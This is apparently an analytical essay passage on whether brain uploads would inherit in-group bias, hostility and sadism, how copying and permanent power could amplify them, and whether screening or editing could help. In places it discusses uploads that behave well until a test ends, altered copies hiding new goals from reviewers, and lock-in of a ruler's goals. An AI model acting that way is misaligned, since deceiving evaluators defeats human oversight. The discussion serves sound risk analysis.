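Researchers have also tried to change group bias by acting on the brain directly. In *Neuromodulation of Group Prejudice and Religious Belief* (2016), Holbrook, Izuma and colleagues aimed magnetic pulses at the posterior medial frontal cortex, a region that helps people notice problems and adjust to them. A 40-second burst of 600 pulses reduces activity there for about an hour. Of the 38 students in the study, 19 received the pulses and 19 received a much weaker imitation. All wrote about their own death, then read two essays supposedly by Latin American immigrants, one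 praising the United States and the other criticising it.

On a scale from 1 to 8, the stimulated students rated the critic 4.10 on average, compared with 2.93 from the others. The stimulated students also rated the admirer of America half a point higher, though this difference could be due to chance. So some of the change may have been general good humour rather than less prejudice.

The sample is tiny, and the true effect on ratings of the critic could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 2.06 points. Four students went into the imitation group because the equipment couldn't deliver pulses strong enough for them, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Real pulses can be uncomfortable, and weak ones presumably feel different. Students who read the admirer's essay first also rated the critic 1.1 points higher than students who read the critic's essay first, a difference almost as large as the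 magnet's effect.

Four years later, Holbrook, Iacoboni and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief*, repeated the experiment with 96 students and gave the comparison group real pulses to a different part of the brain. The pulses again reduced religious belief among students who had written about death, but had no significant effect on group bias ($p = 0.56$). Because most of the students were Latino, the essays this time featured a transfer student criticising their university, and most people are less attached to their university than to their country. That might explain why the effect on group bias did not recur, but it is at least as likely that the first result was a fluke, especially since Boucher, Ozdemir and colleagues (2021), in *Sham-derived effects and the minimal reliability of theta burst stimulation*, question whether this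 type of stimulation works consistently.

If the 2016 result is right, two people with the same wiring can differ in prejudice for an hour because one brain region is more active in one of them. An emulation also starts from some state of activity, which someone has to choose. The brain's last natural state before preservation would be an odd choice, because the person was dying at the time.

### Learning rules, and how a good copy could drift

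Nobody can yet imitate this chemistry well enough. Zanichelli and colleagues write that existing models largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. They offer only a glimpse of how synapses change, and leave aside whether an emulation would preserve anyone's personality. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, had to omit hormones and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He writes that it is "absolutely unclear" how much accuracy it would take to preserve a person's identity.

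Brains change at several speeds. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and researchers understand this fairly well. Over seconds, synapses briefly strengthen or weaken. Over minutes and hours, learning changes them more lastingly, and over days and weeks the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. The slower the change, the more it depends on molecular machinery that nobody has fully described. Researchers also can't easily watch the slower changes happen, because the methods that show every synapse in detail destroy the tissue.

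Most of today's models avoid the problem by keeping the strength of every connection fixed. A human emulation of this kind could react sensibly for perhaps a few minutes, but it couldn't learn anyone's name. An upload living among people would need rules for how its synapses change, and those rules might be slightly wrong.

Slightly wrong learning rules would be less likely to produce gibberish than a coherent person with altered moods and character, as might happen after years on a drug. That person could be kinder or crueller than the original. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change how people process emotions, and tranquillisers such as Valium make it harder to form memories. Linssen and Koene mention a common variant of the COMT gene that affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine and has been linked to better working memory. By contrast, some patients can lose a large amount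 of brain tissue and still think and talk.

A simple calculation shows how this might affect in-group bias. Suppose that an upload keeps an estimate $w$ of how likely outsiders are to cooperate. After a good experience it moves the estimate a fraction $a$ of the way towards 1, and after a bad one a fraction $b$ of the way towards 0. If outsiders really cooperate with probability $p$, the estimate settles, on average, where the two movements balance:

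$$p\,a\,(1-w) = (1-p)\,b\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose outsiders cooperate four times out of five. The original person learned equally from good and bad experiences ($a = b = 0.1$) and correctly estimated the rate of cooperation at 0.8. If an error in the program makes the copy react four times as strongly to bad experiences ($b = 0.4$), its estimate falls to 0.5. In the stag hunt game that Imagawa and colleagues used, a sensible player stops cooperating when the estimate drops below 0.5. An error in the other direction, with $b = 0.05$, would raise the estimate to 0.89 and make the copy too trusting.

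Real learning is much more complicated, and nobody knows how large the errors would be. But the example shows that a copy could become suspicious of outsiders even if it inherited no extra suspicion and outsiders did nothing to deserve it. With these numbers, the change would also be quick, since the estimate gets halfway from 0.8 to 0.5 after about four meetings.

Errors in a copy's learning rules are difficult to catch. Linssen and Koene propose to measure fidelity with a large battery of tests, from mazes and memory tasks to measures of social understanding and helpfulness, and to compare the upload's profile with the original's. They suggest testing directly after the upload, before the experience of being an upload can change the person. That would be a sensible way to find errors in the wiring, but a copy with faulty learning rules would pass because it would still have all the right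 memories and opinions that day.

The tests also measure how closely an emulation resembles the original person, not how morally good it is. Linssen and Koene expect an emulation of someone with dyslexia to have dyslexia too. By the same standard, an emulation of a sadist that no longer enjoyed hurting people would count as a poor copy.

Builders would probably reuse most of the learning rules from one upload to the next, since much of what makes individuals different seems to lie in the brain's wiring. A mistake in those rules could therefore shift every upload's traits in the same direction, whoever the originals were.

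### Is an upload unchanged?

Even builders who try to copy a person exactly will shape the upload's temperament, because the original's body is gone and they have to choose what to simulate in its place. They have to decide whether the upload feels hunger, and whether its testosterone stays at an ordinary level or rises when somebody challenges the upload, as it does in many men.

Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to change when someone leaves their biological body. Some of these changes might be for the better. An upload needn't fear hunger or a beating, and if it has a recent backup, it may not even fear being killed. Much human hostility is a response to threat, so uploads that felt this safe might be less hostile.

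An end to ageing might reduce hostility to outsiders less than one would hope. Some psychologists have argued that reminders of death make people cling to their group and reject outsiders, in which case beings that didn't age might be more tolerant. But Holbrook and colleagues found no sign of this effect on group prejudice in their 2020 experiment, and they note that other researchers have also failed to reproduce it. An upload could also still die if someone deleted it and its backups.

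Uploads would also have new things to fight about. Running one at human speed would probably take thousands of processors, so uploads might compete for hardware as foragers competed for land. Linssen and Koene imagine a market in which the rich buy accurate, fast emulations and the poor buy cheap ones that leave them mentally or physically impaired. A cheap emulation might cause mental disorders that don't exist in nature. People with cheap emulations would have a grievance, and those who could afford better might look down on them. Linssen and Koene also mention blackmailers who infect the computer with a virus that tortures the upload until someone pays. An upload that had been tortured this way, or had heard of it happening, might reasonably see strangers as a threat.

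The most obvious new division is between uploads and biological people. It would be far more noticeable than a preference for Klee over Kandinsky. In Deschrijver and Ramsey's experiments, even a different coin toss was enough to make people less generous. If uploads ran at high speed, biological people would seem unbearably slow to them. Some biological people would insist that uploads weren't people.

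Uploads and biological people could be divided without becoming violent. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* separates avoiding outsiders, distrusting them, favouring one's own group and thinking it permissible to harm others. On the Bogardus scale, one of the oldest measures, people say whether they would accept a member of another group as a relative by marriage, a close friend, a neighbour, a co-worker, a fellow citizen or just a visitor. An upload might happily accept biological people as co-workers but not as relatives by marriage. How far its bias went beyond that would depend partly on whether the two groups had reason to fear each other, and on how the uploads around it behaved. In the Slovak classrooms, teenagers treated Roma and majority partners alike until a classmate set a bad example.

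Triggers can also outlast the conditions that created them. A man who grew up hungry may keep guarding his food long after he becomes rich. His upload would never have needed to eat, but it would have the same childhood memories and might guard its processors in the same way.

### Trait by trait

The table below assumes an accurate copy with working learning rules. The answers about chemistry are the least certain, because the experiments on hormones are weak. Sadistic pleasure depends more on the brain's own reward signals, such as dopamine, than on hormones from the body. A model that left those signals out would probably not enjoy anything, including cruelty.

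| | Would a copy have the mechanism? | Does it need body chemistry? | Does it need a trigger? | How much do people differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group bias | Yes, along with the person's existing loyalties | Probably not, though hormones may change its strength | Hardly any; a label or a coin toss is enough | Considerably, and far more within nations than between them |
| Out-group hostility | Yes, including old grudges and the readiness to answer a threat | Possibly; the oxytocin and testosterone studies conflict | Usually, such as a threat, a moral enemy or a bad example | Widely; German students who gave money away split about evenly over harming far-right supporters |
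| Dehumanization | Yes, to the extent that it is more than dislike | No good evidence that it does | Often, such as war, propaganda or something to gain | Widely; in a wartime survey, a quarter of Israelis put Palestinians much further below their own group than the average respondent did |
| Sadism | The reward system, always; a strong taste for cruelty, only if the original had one | Brain reward signals, yes; body hormones, unknown | A victim who suffers; boredom makes it more likely | Greatly; most people reject nearly every sadistic statement, and a few agree with many |

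## What would copying and concentrated power do to these traits?

A cruel person today has only one body and a few decades in which to do harm. Neighbours can move away from him, the police can lock him up, and his children will probably be less cruel than he is, since they inherit only part of his character. An upload could make exact copies of itself and wouldn't age, so a trait that does limited damage among biological people could do far more among uploads, even if it were no more common and no stronger. Nobody has seen a society of uploads, so every claim about one is extrapolated from arithmetic or from how biological people behave.

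### One bad founder

Suppose that 1% of people are severe sadists. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one reliably. If builders scan $N$ people at random, and a share $q$ of the population has the trait, the chance of scanning at least one person who has it is

$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

The table assumes that $q = 0.01$ and that every founder (a person whose brain the builders scan) supplies the same number of copies.

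| Founders | Chance that at least one is a severe sadist | Share of uploads that each founder supplies | Chance that half of all uploads or more are severe sadists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | About 1 in 40 million |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | Practically zero |

The expected share of severe sadists is 1% in every row, but with a single founder there is a 99% chance that no upload starts out as a severe sadist and a 1% chance that every upload does.

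A hundred founders would be much safer than one if the copies of 99 decent people could keep the copies of one sadist in check. But if a single sadist could do irreparable harm, for example by getting hold of a weapon, every extra founder would add to the risk.

Founders would hardly supply equal numbers of copies, because employers would want the best workers. If founder $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of all uploads, then

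$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

gives the number of equal founders that would make the share of sadists just as unpredictable. Take ten founders, one of whom supplies 90% of the uploads while the other nine split the rest evenly. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is then about 1.2, so this population is nearly as much of a gamble as one with a single founder.

The shares could also change later. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition could drive uploads' wages down to the cost of the hardware they run on. Even a modest advantage in productivity would then let one founder's copies outbid the others for hardware. If a sadist's copies began as 1% of the population and multiplied by 10% more than everyone else's in each round of copying, they would make up half of it after about 48 rounds. However, there is no evidence that sadists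 would be better workers, and if their copies multiplied more slowly than everyone else's, their share would shrink.

### Rulers who don't die

A sadistic minority would be most dangerous if it ruled. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) warns about "malevolent" people, meaning those with very high levels of at least some Dark Tetrad traits. Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and made their loved ones watch. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler ordered executioners to hang the plotters with piano wire and film them dying. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

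Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had had access to mind uploading and to AI that served his goals. Such a ruler might take control of the Earth and keep it forever, with nobody left to restrain his cruelty.

Death has been one of the few things to end this kind of rule. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. An uploaded dictator wouldn't die of old age, and one who ruled the world would have no foreign armies to fear.

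Over thousands of years, an uploaded ruler might change his mind or lose control of his officials. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes ways to prevent both. An institution could store a mind in many places and use error correction to keep every copy intact. For each important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, brief it and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently, in case the briefing influenced the answer, and have them debate the decision. An institution that already dominated the world could probably pursue its original goals in this way for millions of years.

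That is a claim about what is feasible, and the essay acknowledges that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. A dictator also wouldn't need to upload himself, since designed AI could preserve his goals too. He might even prefer AI to a copy of himself. Stalin repeatedly turned on his former comrades, and a copy of Stalin would expect the original to turn on it too.

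### Was it the man or the system?

Althaus and Baumann raise several doubts about their own argument, including the effect of hindsight. Historians and journalists probably look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. Hindsight doesn't easily explain some of the evidence, such as Hitler's fondness for the film. But a fair test would also need to count the cruel leaders who did little harm. A prime minister who would have enjoyed such a film, but who faced independent courts and regular elections, may have left no evidence of that cruelty.

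Another doubt is that ideology and institutions may matter more than character. Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities, but they argue that leaders still make a difference, especially in autocracies. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm. This comparison holds the official ideology roughly constant, but other things differed. Khrushchev took over a country whose senior officials had lived through Stalin's purges and had good reason not to want more.

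Power itself may also corrupt people. If it does, choosing a kind founder would help less, because even a kind upload could be corrupted over a thousand years of rule. The arrival of uploads could easily be a time of political instability, which would add to the problem because people who are reluctant to murder or betray their rivals are at a disadvantage in a revolution.

The historical evidence is suggestive but weak, and Althaus and Baumann say they are only somewhat confident in many of the links they draw. But the argument about uploads rests only on the claim that a cruel person with unlimited power would do more harm than a kind one. That is hard to doubt, even if cruel rulers didn't cause most past atrocities.

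### Who gets power

Malevolent people may be more likely than others to end up in charge. *What is malevolence?*, by Althaus and two co-authors, cites a meta-analysis which estimated that 4.5% of adults in Western countries are psychopaths. The figure was 12.9% among managers, executives and some other professionals. Both estimates depend heavily on the method. A checklist that relies more on criminal behaviour gave only 1.2% for the general population.

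Politicians may also score higher on the dark traits than other people. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points above German students on a five-point scale for $D$, the proposed common core of these traits. The candidates answered only six questions, and students are an odd comparison group.

It makes sense that narcissists would want fame and that skilled manipulators would sometimes get it. The evidence about sadism is weaker. Some studies link sadism to a desire for dominance, but Althaus and his co-authors note that the link may be due to other dark traits that tend to accompany it. Dark traits can also keep people out of power. Psychopathy, for example, is associated with imprisonment and homelessness.

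If, however, severe sadists were three times as common among people who got themselves uploaded as among everyone else, the chance of at least one among ten founders would rise from 9.6% to 26%. Psychopathy is about three times as common among the professionals as in the general population.

### Fanatics

People without dark traits can also do enormous harm if they are sure they are right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800, and that fanatical movements and regimes were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. These figures depend on many judgement calls about what drove each event, and the people who made them say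 they aren't historians.

Many fanatics are unselfish and will die for their cause, which few narcissists would do. But fanaticism and dark traits often occur together, because people with dark traits lead fanatical movements and ordinary people in search of meaning follow them. Althaus says in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that the two may not be clearly separable.

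Fanatics may want their enemies to suffer because they think the suffering is just. The fanaticism essay reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% held all three views.

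At a rate of 11%, a random group of ten founders would have a 69% chance of including at least one such person. But agreeing with a statement about hell has no consequences, and some of these people might be horrified if somebody offered to build it. The samples were also small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country. Still, the survey suggests that a wish for endless punishment could be much more common than severe sadism, and uploads would be the first beings anyone could punish that way.

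A larger survey supports the same conclusion. *What is malevolence?* reports that nearly 17% of more than 37,000 people said they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Althaus and his co-authors treat this as a sign of sadism, but many who agreed may have been thinking of a particular person who had hurt them.

In the discussion under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader disputed that fanaticism is the main danger, arguing that the Mongols killed on a vast scale simply to build an empire and that European colonizers won because they had better weapons. On this view, such harm happens because one side is much stronger than the other, and ideology makes little difference. The reply was that overwhelming American power after the Cold War coincided with relatively few wars between states, so the values of the powerful must matter.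 Conquerors who only want an empire also have no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

The reader also argued that values can drift, so even a benevolent ruler is dangerous if nobody else is strong enough to resist. This applies especially well to uploads, because a small error in an upload's learning rules could turn a trusting person into a suspicious one within a few bad encounters. Other independent powers might be able to stop such an upload, but not if it already controlled everything.

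### Loyalty among copies

Copying would also create a new kind of in-group. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, explains that he calls all the uploads descended from one human a clan. The members of a clan would share a childhood and every memory up to when they were copied. People are more generous to a stranger whose coin toss matched their own, so it is reasonable to guess that many uploads would favour their copies.

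But nobody has ever met a copy of themselves, so the guess could be wrong. Two copies of a married man would remember the same wedding and think of the same house as home, so they might become bitter rivals.

Shulman expects some clans to go much further than favouritism and become what he calls superorganisms, groups of related uploads willing to die for their shared goals. One reason is economic. An employer could save a worker's state when she was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. This might multiply her output several times over, but only if the copies didn't mind being deleted. Some people might not mind. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who thought this way might regard deletion as no worse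 than forgetting an evening, provided a copy saved the night before took over.

Altruists in Choi and Bowles's model lose out because most of the benefit they produce goes to others, so their altruism needs war to survive. A clan of copies wouldn't need war to stay generous, because an upload who cared about its copies as much as itself would count the whole benefit as a gain and contribute gladly.

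But it could make war more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies and would regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions. Threats of retaliation, which have helped restrain nuclear powers, would therefore deter it much less.

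### An army of one person

A government could use the same method to staff its army and police. Shulman suggests testing a saved copy thoroughly for loyalty, running it in huge numbers, and replacing each running copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its values could drift. There could be one officer of this kind for every other resident. He points out that the method would work equally well for enforcing a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. It could also help hostile states trust each other, because each could supply inspectors whose loyalties it knew and whose memories it would erase afterwards.

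Tyrants have always depended on many different people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse. Suppose that each of a hundred guards has a 5% chance of refusing to shoot prisoners. If they are a hundred different people who decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Suppose a guard has a 5% chance of refusing an order. Fresh copies of that guard in nearly the same situation will mostly make the same choice, so the chance that at least one refuses is not much more than 5%. The chance would be higher in a group of different human guards who decided independently. The real difference would be smaller, since human guards influence one another and copies would have slightly different experiences. A government that had tested its guard beforehand could also pick one who never refused.

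Replacing the copies would also keep them from unlearning some of their bias, an effect Shulman doesn't discuss. Much in-group bias seems to come from expecting outsiders to behave badly, and people can discover that this expectation is wrong. But if the original distrusted a minority when it was scanned, every police officer whose memory was reset to that point each day would go on distrusting that minority, however well its members behaved.

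Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates how far loyalty among copies would reach. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that shared values usually weaken as groups grow. The parts of one brain have more in common than the members of a species do, and people in a firm share more values than people in a nation. Copies would also have to specialise, and there may be no easy way to merge what a surgeon has learned with what her copy has learned as a lawyer. A clan that kept all its members identical would therefore fall behind at most tasks.

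Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits Shulman expects from self-sacrifice. An upload could agree, before being copied, that each copy would get certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its expenses. He concedes that workers copied from the same highly trained upload would coordinate a bit better, but sees no reason to expect much more than that at larger scales.

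Hanson's objections are strong against the idea that one clan would take over the economy, but they matter less for the danger of an obedient army. Guards don't have to be innovative, and they can all do much the same job. A state could buy its software, food and steel from a diverse economy and still staff its prisons with copies of one man.

A clan could also be dangerous without ruling anything. If 1% of ten billion biological people were severe sadists, there would be 100 million of them, mostly strangers to one another. Ten billion uploads copied in equal numbers from a hundred founders, one of them a severe sadist, would also include 100 million severe sadists, but these would all remember the same life and might trust each other from the start. If they were as treacherous as many people with dark traits, though, they might trust each other less than strangers do.

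### Victims who are cheap to make

Uploads could be victims as well as rulers. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company deliberately changes Emma until she is safe and useful, so she isn't a faithful emulation of anyone. Whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It deceives her about whether she has escaped, and subjects her to bereavement and betrayal to see whether her goals change. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. One stage of this process lasts about ten million years for her and less than two years for the company.

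Bradley and Saad use the story, which they say isn't a prediction, to show how many wrongs people could easily commit against a mind they can copy, reset and delete. Once a company has paid to develop such a mind, it can run more copies cheaply and sell their labour.

Nobody in the story has to be a sadist, because the company wants a product and its customers want their taxes done. Bradley and Saad compare this to the market for meat, where many people choose the cheaper product over one from animals that lived well. They add that the company has a motive to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, which it could do without preventing her suffering. In the broken-thumb experiment, a short description of a stranger's inner life made people less willing to hurt him for money, so a company selling emulated labour would have good reason to keep such descriptions from its customers.

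It might also argue that Emma's suffering prevents something worse, such as a takeover by less careful builders. Bradley and Saad reply that people have often committed atrocities against an out-group for the supposed good of their own group. Emma would be an easy out-group to overlook because she has no country or relatives, and people who doubted that a program could feel anything would be indifferent even without propaganda.

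Some people who acquired copies would be cruel. Bradley and Saad mention sadistic private users, armies and totalitarian regimes. Someone who tortures a biological human has to find a victim, hide the crime and stop when the victim dies, but someone with a stolen copy of an upload could torture it at home, restore it from a backup and start again. If they had enough hardware to run a hundred copies a thousand times faster than a biological brain, the copies would together experience about 274 years in one day.

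Rescue would be difficult. Police could search a house for a prisoner, but a computer on which someone was being tortured might look like any other. The fanaticism essay adds that foreign governments might be slow to act against a regime that abused digital minds, because they would be unsure whether such minds could suffer.

Nobody knows how many sadists would want to do this. Chester's experiments suggest that their pleasure depends on believing the victim really suffers, so a convincing emulation might appeal to them more than a character in a video game. But people who enjoy watching pain couldn't follow a victim who lived a thousand times faster than them. Althaus and his co-authors list as an open question how motivated powerful sadists would be to create suffering they couldn't observe. If they need to watch, their attention would limit the harm, though an uploaded sadist could speed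 himself up to match the victim.

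## Could the traits be screened out, edited out or outgrown?

Builders worried about these traits could refuse to scan people who have them, edit an upload after the scan, or let uploads live among outsiders and hope the uploads improve.

### Choosing whom to scan

Althaus and Baumann think screening candidates for malevolence would be crucial, especially for the first uploads, because they might have great power over everything that followed. Rejecting one cruel candidate could prevent millions of cruel copies.

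Most existing tests of dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, and people can lie in both. The students who told Buckels and colleagues whether they found hurting people exciting had little to lose by admitting it, but someone who hoped to be uploaded and live for thousands of years would have a strong reason to deny it.

Screening would also most need to identify psychopaths who avoid getting caught, but researchers know least about them because they have mostly studied psychopaths in prison. Robert Hare's widely used psychopathy checklist covers impulsiveness and quick anger as well as cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, so an impulsive person would score higher than an equally cruel and manipulative person with good self-control. Althaus and Baumann think the person with good self-control is probably more dangerous, since self-control helps people avoid getting caught.

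Experienced judges of character make mistakes too. Winston Churchill said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, then added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". Althaus and Baumann point out that he may have said this for the sake of the alliance.

A candidate would find it harder to fool former spouses, colleagues and neighbours than to cheat on a questionnaire. Governments already interview such people before giving anyone access to top-secret information. But a skilled manipulator may have charmed old friends or could bribe them. Former subordinates would probably be better witnesses than former bosses, since manipulative people have less reason to charm those who can't help them.

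Brain measurements might be harder still to fake. Researchers could scan the candidate's brain while the candidate watches someone in pain, and look for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. Althaus and Baumann say this would take substantial scientific progress. Researchers would need known examples to calibrate the test, and the examples they have are mostly diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from undiagnosed ones. A lack of distress could also be innocent, for instance in a surgeon who has seen many injuries. When Cikara and colleagues scanned baseball fans, the scans predicted hostility hardly better than the fans' own reports did.

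Once a brain has been scanned, builders could test the emulation. They could provoke it, leave it in bad company or offer it a helpless victim, then restore it to its earlier state and try something else. This could reveal dispositions that no interview would, such as the Slovak teenagers' readiness to copy a hostile classmate. But the builders would be tormenting a person to learn about them, and an upload that suspected a test could behave well until it was over.

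### What an accurate test would achieve

Suppose that 1% of candidates are severe sadists, and that a test catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). Nobody has a test this good. If 10,000 people took it, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sadists | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
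| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people flagged, or 15%, are severe sadists. In general, if $q$ is the share of people with the trait, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share of flagged people who have it is

$$\frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)(1-c)} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15.$$

Most flagged people are innocent because innocent people outnumber the rest 99 to 1, so there are many more of them to flag by mistake. Treating a positive result as proof would therefore be unfair. Althaus and Baumann also warn that governments could abuse such tests by falsely labelling their opponents as psychopaths.

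When choosing founders, however, false alarms matter little as long as there are plenty of volunteers. The more important figure is the share of severe sadists among the people cleared, which is about one in 940, compared with one in 100 before the test. With a hundred founders, the chance of including at least one severe sadist falls from 63% to 10%.

This benefit depends on the test working against people who try to beat it. If the test caught only 20% of severe sadists because the rest had learned what to say, the chance would still be 57%. Using several tests would help, but less than one might hope, because a person who can fool an interviewer can often fool friends too.

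Screening also can't guarantee that later generations of uploads stay free of cruelty. Competition could change which uploads multiply, and former child soldiers' accounts suggest that people can learn to enjoy violence.

In-group bias is harder to screen out because nearly everyone has it. Builders could still prefer people with less of it, such as the many generous and impartial participants Böhm and colleagues found. But those participants were impartial between particular groups. Most of the Nyangatom favoured their own group when the other group was a hostile neighbour. A candidate who treats Dortmund and Schalke football fans alike might still side with uploads against biological people, and nobody can test for that before uploads exist.

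### The debate over moral enhancement

If nearly everyone has a trait, the alternative to tolerating it is to change people. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for trying to do so in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They say that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future, and their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. These limits mattered less when a violent person could kill only a few others. Persson and Savulescu want researchers to look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice now that a small group might kill millions. These could include drugs or genetic methods if they prove safe.

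The philosopher John Harris objects that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, so there would be no merit in being kind if a treatment made cruelty impossible. Persson and Savulescu reply that people with stronger sympathy would still act for reasons, as the most moral people do now, and we don't consider those people unfree. This is a good answer for treatments that change how strongly someone feels, but it wouldn't justify a device that blocked certain choices altogether.

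Harris's other objection bears more directly on in-group bias. The philosopher Thomas Douglas had suggested that weakening people's aversion to certain racial groups could count as moral enhancement. Harris answered that racism depends on false beliefs and careless generalisation as well as gut reaction, so the remedy is evidence and argument. Experiments partly support him, because people's bias often follows their expectations about how outsiders will behave. But people also favoured strangers whose coin toss had matched their own, and it's hard to see what false belief one could correct in that case.

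For now, the debate is mostly about treatments that don't exist. Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for malevolence, and the experiments with oxytocin and magnetic pulses are too weak to be a guide.

### Digital drugs

Software would make such treatments easier to develop. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 14* describe augmentation, one of the methods for giving a powerful AI good motives in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It starts with a creature whose motives are already desirable and makes it smarter. Uploads suit this method because they would probably have human desires, "at least at the start".

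Bostrom considers people's tendency towards evil intolerable in any system that is about to gain overwhelming power, and would prefer a system more reliably compassionate than people are. For emulations, he suggests the digital equivalent of mood-altering drugs. Builders could reach every part of an emulated brain directly, and they could give a drug to one of two identical copies and compare the results, which no doctor can do with a patient.

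He also describes a safeguard for making emulations more intelligent, which builders could use when adjusting motives too. They would first alter a few copies. Unaltered copies would then study the altered ones, and the rest would receive the change only if the reviewers were satisfied. If the change had corrupted any copies, they would be a small minority, and the others could keep them away from important decisions. The changes would have to be small and the reviews long, because an altered copy might hide its new goals or develop a problem only later.

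All this research would use people as test subjects. Bostrom sees risks in both strict and loose rules for it. Strict rules might delay the work so long that uploads became very powerful before their motives were adjusted, or might let less scrupulous teams take the lead. Loose rules would permit many experiments that harm the uploads.

### Editing away the reason to upload

Uploads are attractive partly because we are familiar with how people behave, but nobody has experience of a person whose capacity for hatred has been removed. Each edit may improve an upload's values, but it also makes the upload less like the people whose behaviour we know.

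Precise edits also require builders to understand a good deal about hostility to outsiders before they can safely remove it, and uploading was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. If they understood human motivation well enough to rewrite it, they might be able to design a decent mind without copying anybody.

How much of a problem editing poses depends on how far it changes the person. People who take antidepressants are still recognisably themselves. An edit that makes an unusually suspicious man as trusting as average leaves him a familiar sort of person, but one that makes him unable to suspect anybody leaves him unlike anyone who has ever lived.

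Althaus and Baumann make a similar distinction about genetic selection. They think shifting personality traits by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good, and would rather reduce the number of people at the cruel extreme. Removing the top 1% of a bell curve lowers the average by less than 0.03 standard deviations, so hardly anything changes for everyone else.

Builders could treat severe sadism this way and keep most of what makes uploads familiar. They couldn't do the same with in-group bias, because it isn't confined to extreme cases. Removing it would mean changing almost every upload, and few people could serve as models for the result.

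### Loyalty, trust and anger

An edit could also damage traits worth keeping. Builders could make an upload impartial by making it care more about outsiders or less about insiders. A test that measured only the gap between the two would score an upload that cared about nobody as highly as one that cared about everybody. Triki and colleagues suspect that care for one's own group and readiness to defend it depend partly on the same brain mechanisms. If so, a drug that reduced the hostility might also reduce the care.

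Making an upload more trusting has a similar problem. Suppose builders make an upload more forgiving by having it react only a quarter as strongly to bad experiences with outsiders as to good ones. By the earlier formula for learning, an upload among people who cooperate 80% of the time will come to expect cooperation 94% of the time, which does little harm. Among people who cooperate only 30% of the time, it will expect cooperation 63% of the time, so it would go on trusting people who usually cheat it, and swindlers would soon find it.

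Anger is dangerous, but it also makes people stand up for victims. In Papua New Guinea, third parties spent their own money to punish someone who had treated a stranger selfishly. An upload that never got angry might not attack innocent villagers to avenge its murdered brother, but it also might not intervene when an employer tormented another upload.

Some rulers would want to remove the willingness to disobey. Althaus and Baumann worry that governments could select against rebellion and independence by labelling them "antisocial tendencies". If 5% of guards would refuse to shoot prisoners, an edit that made all the guards calmer and more cooperative might leave none who would refuse.

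### Who agrees, and who decides

A person could agree to specific edits before the scan. Their consent would mean less if they were dying and the company uploaded only people who agreed. They would also be agreeing on behalf of someone who would wake up with different feelings.

An upload's approval after an edit is weak evidence that the edit was right, because the edit may have caused the approval. For example, an upload made more obedient might sincerely thank the people who edited it. Builders could ask an unedited copy instead, but that would mean running a person who might refuse the edit and want to go on living unchanged.

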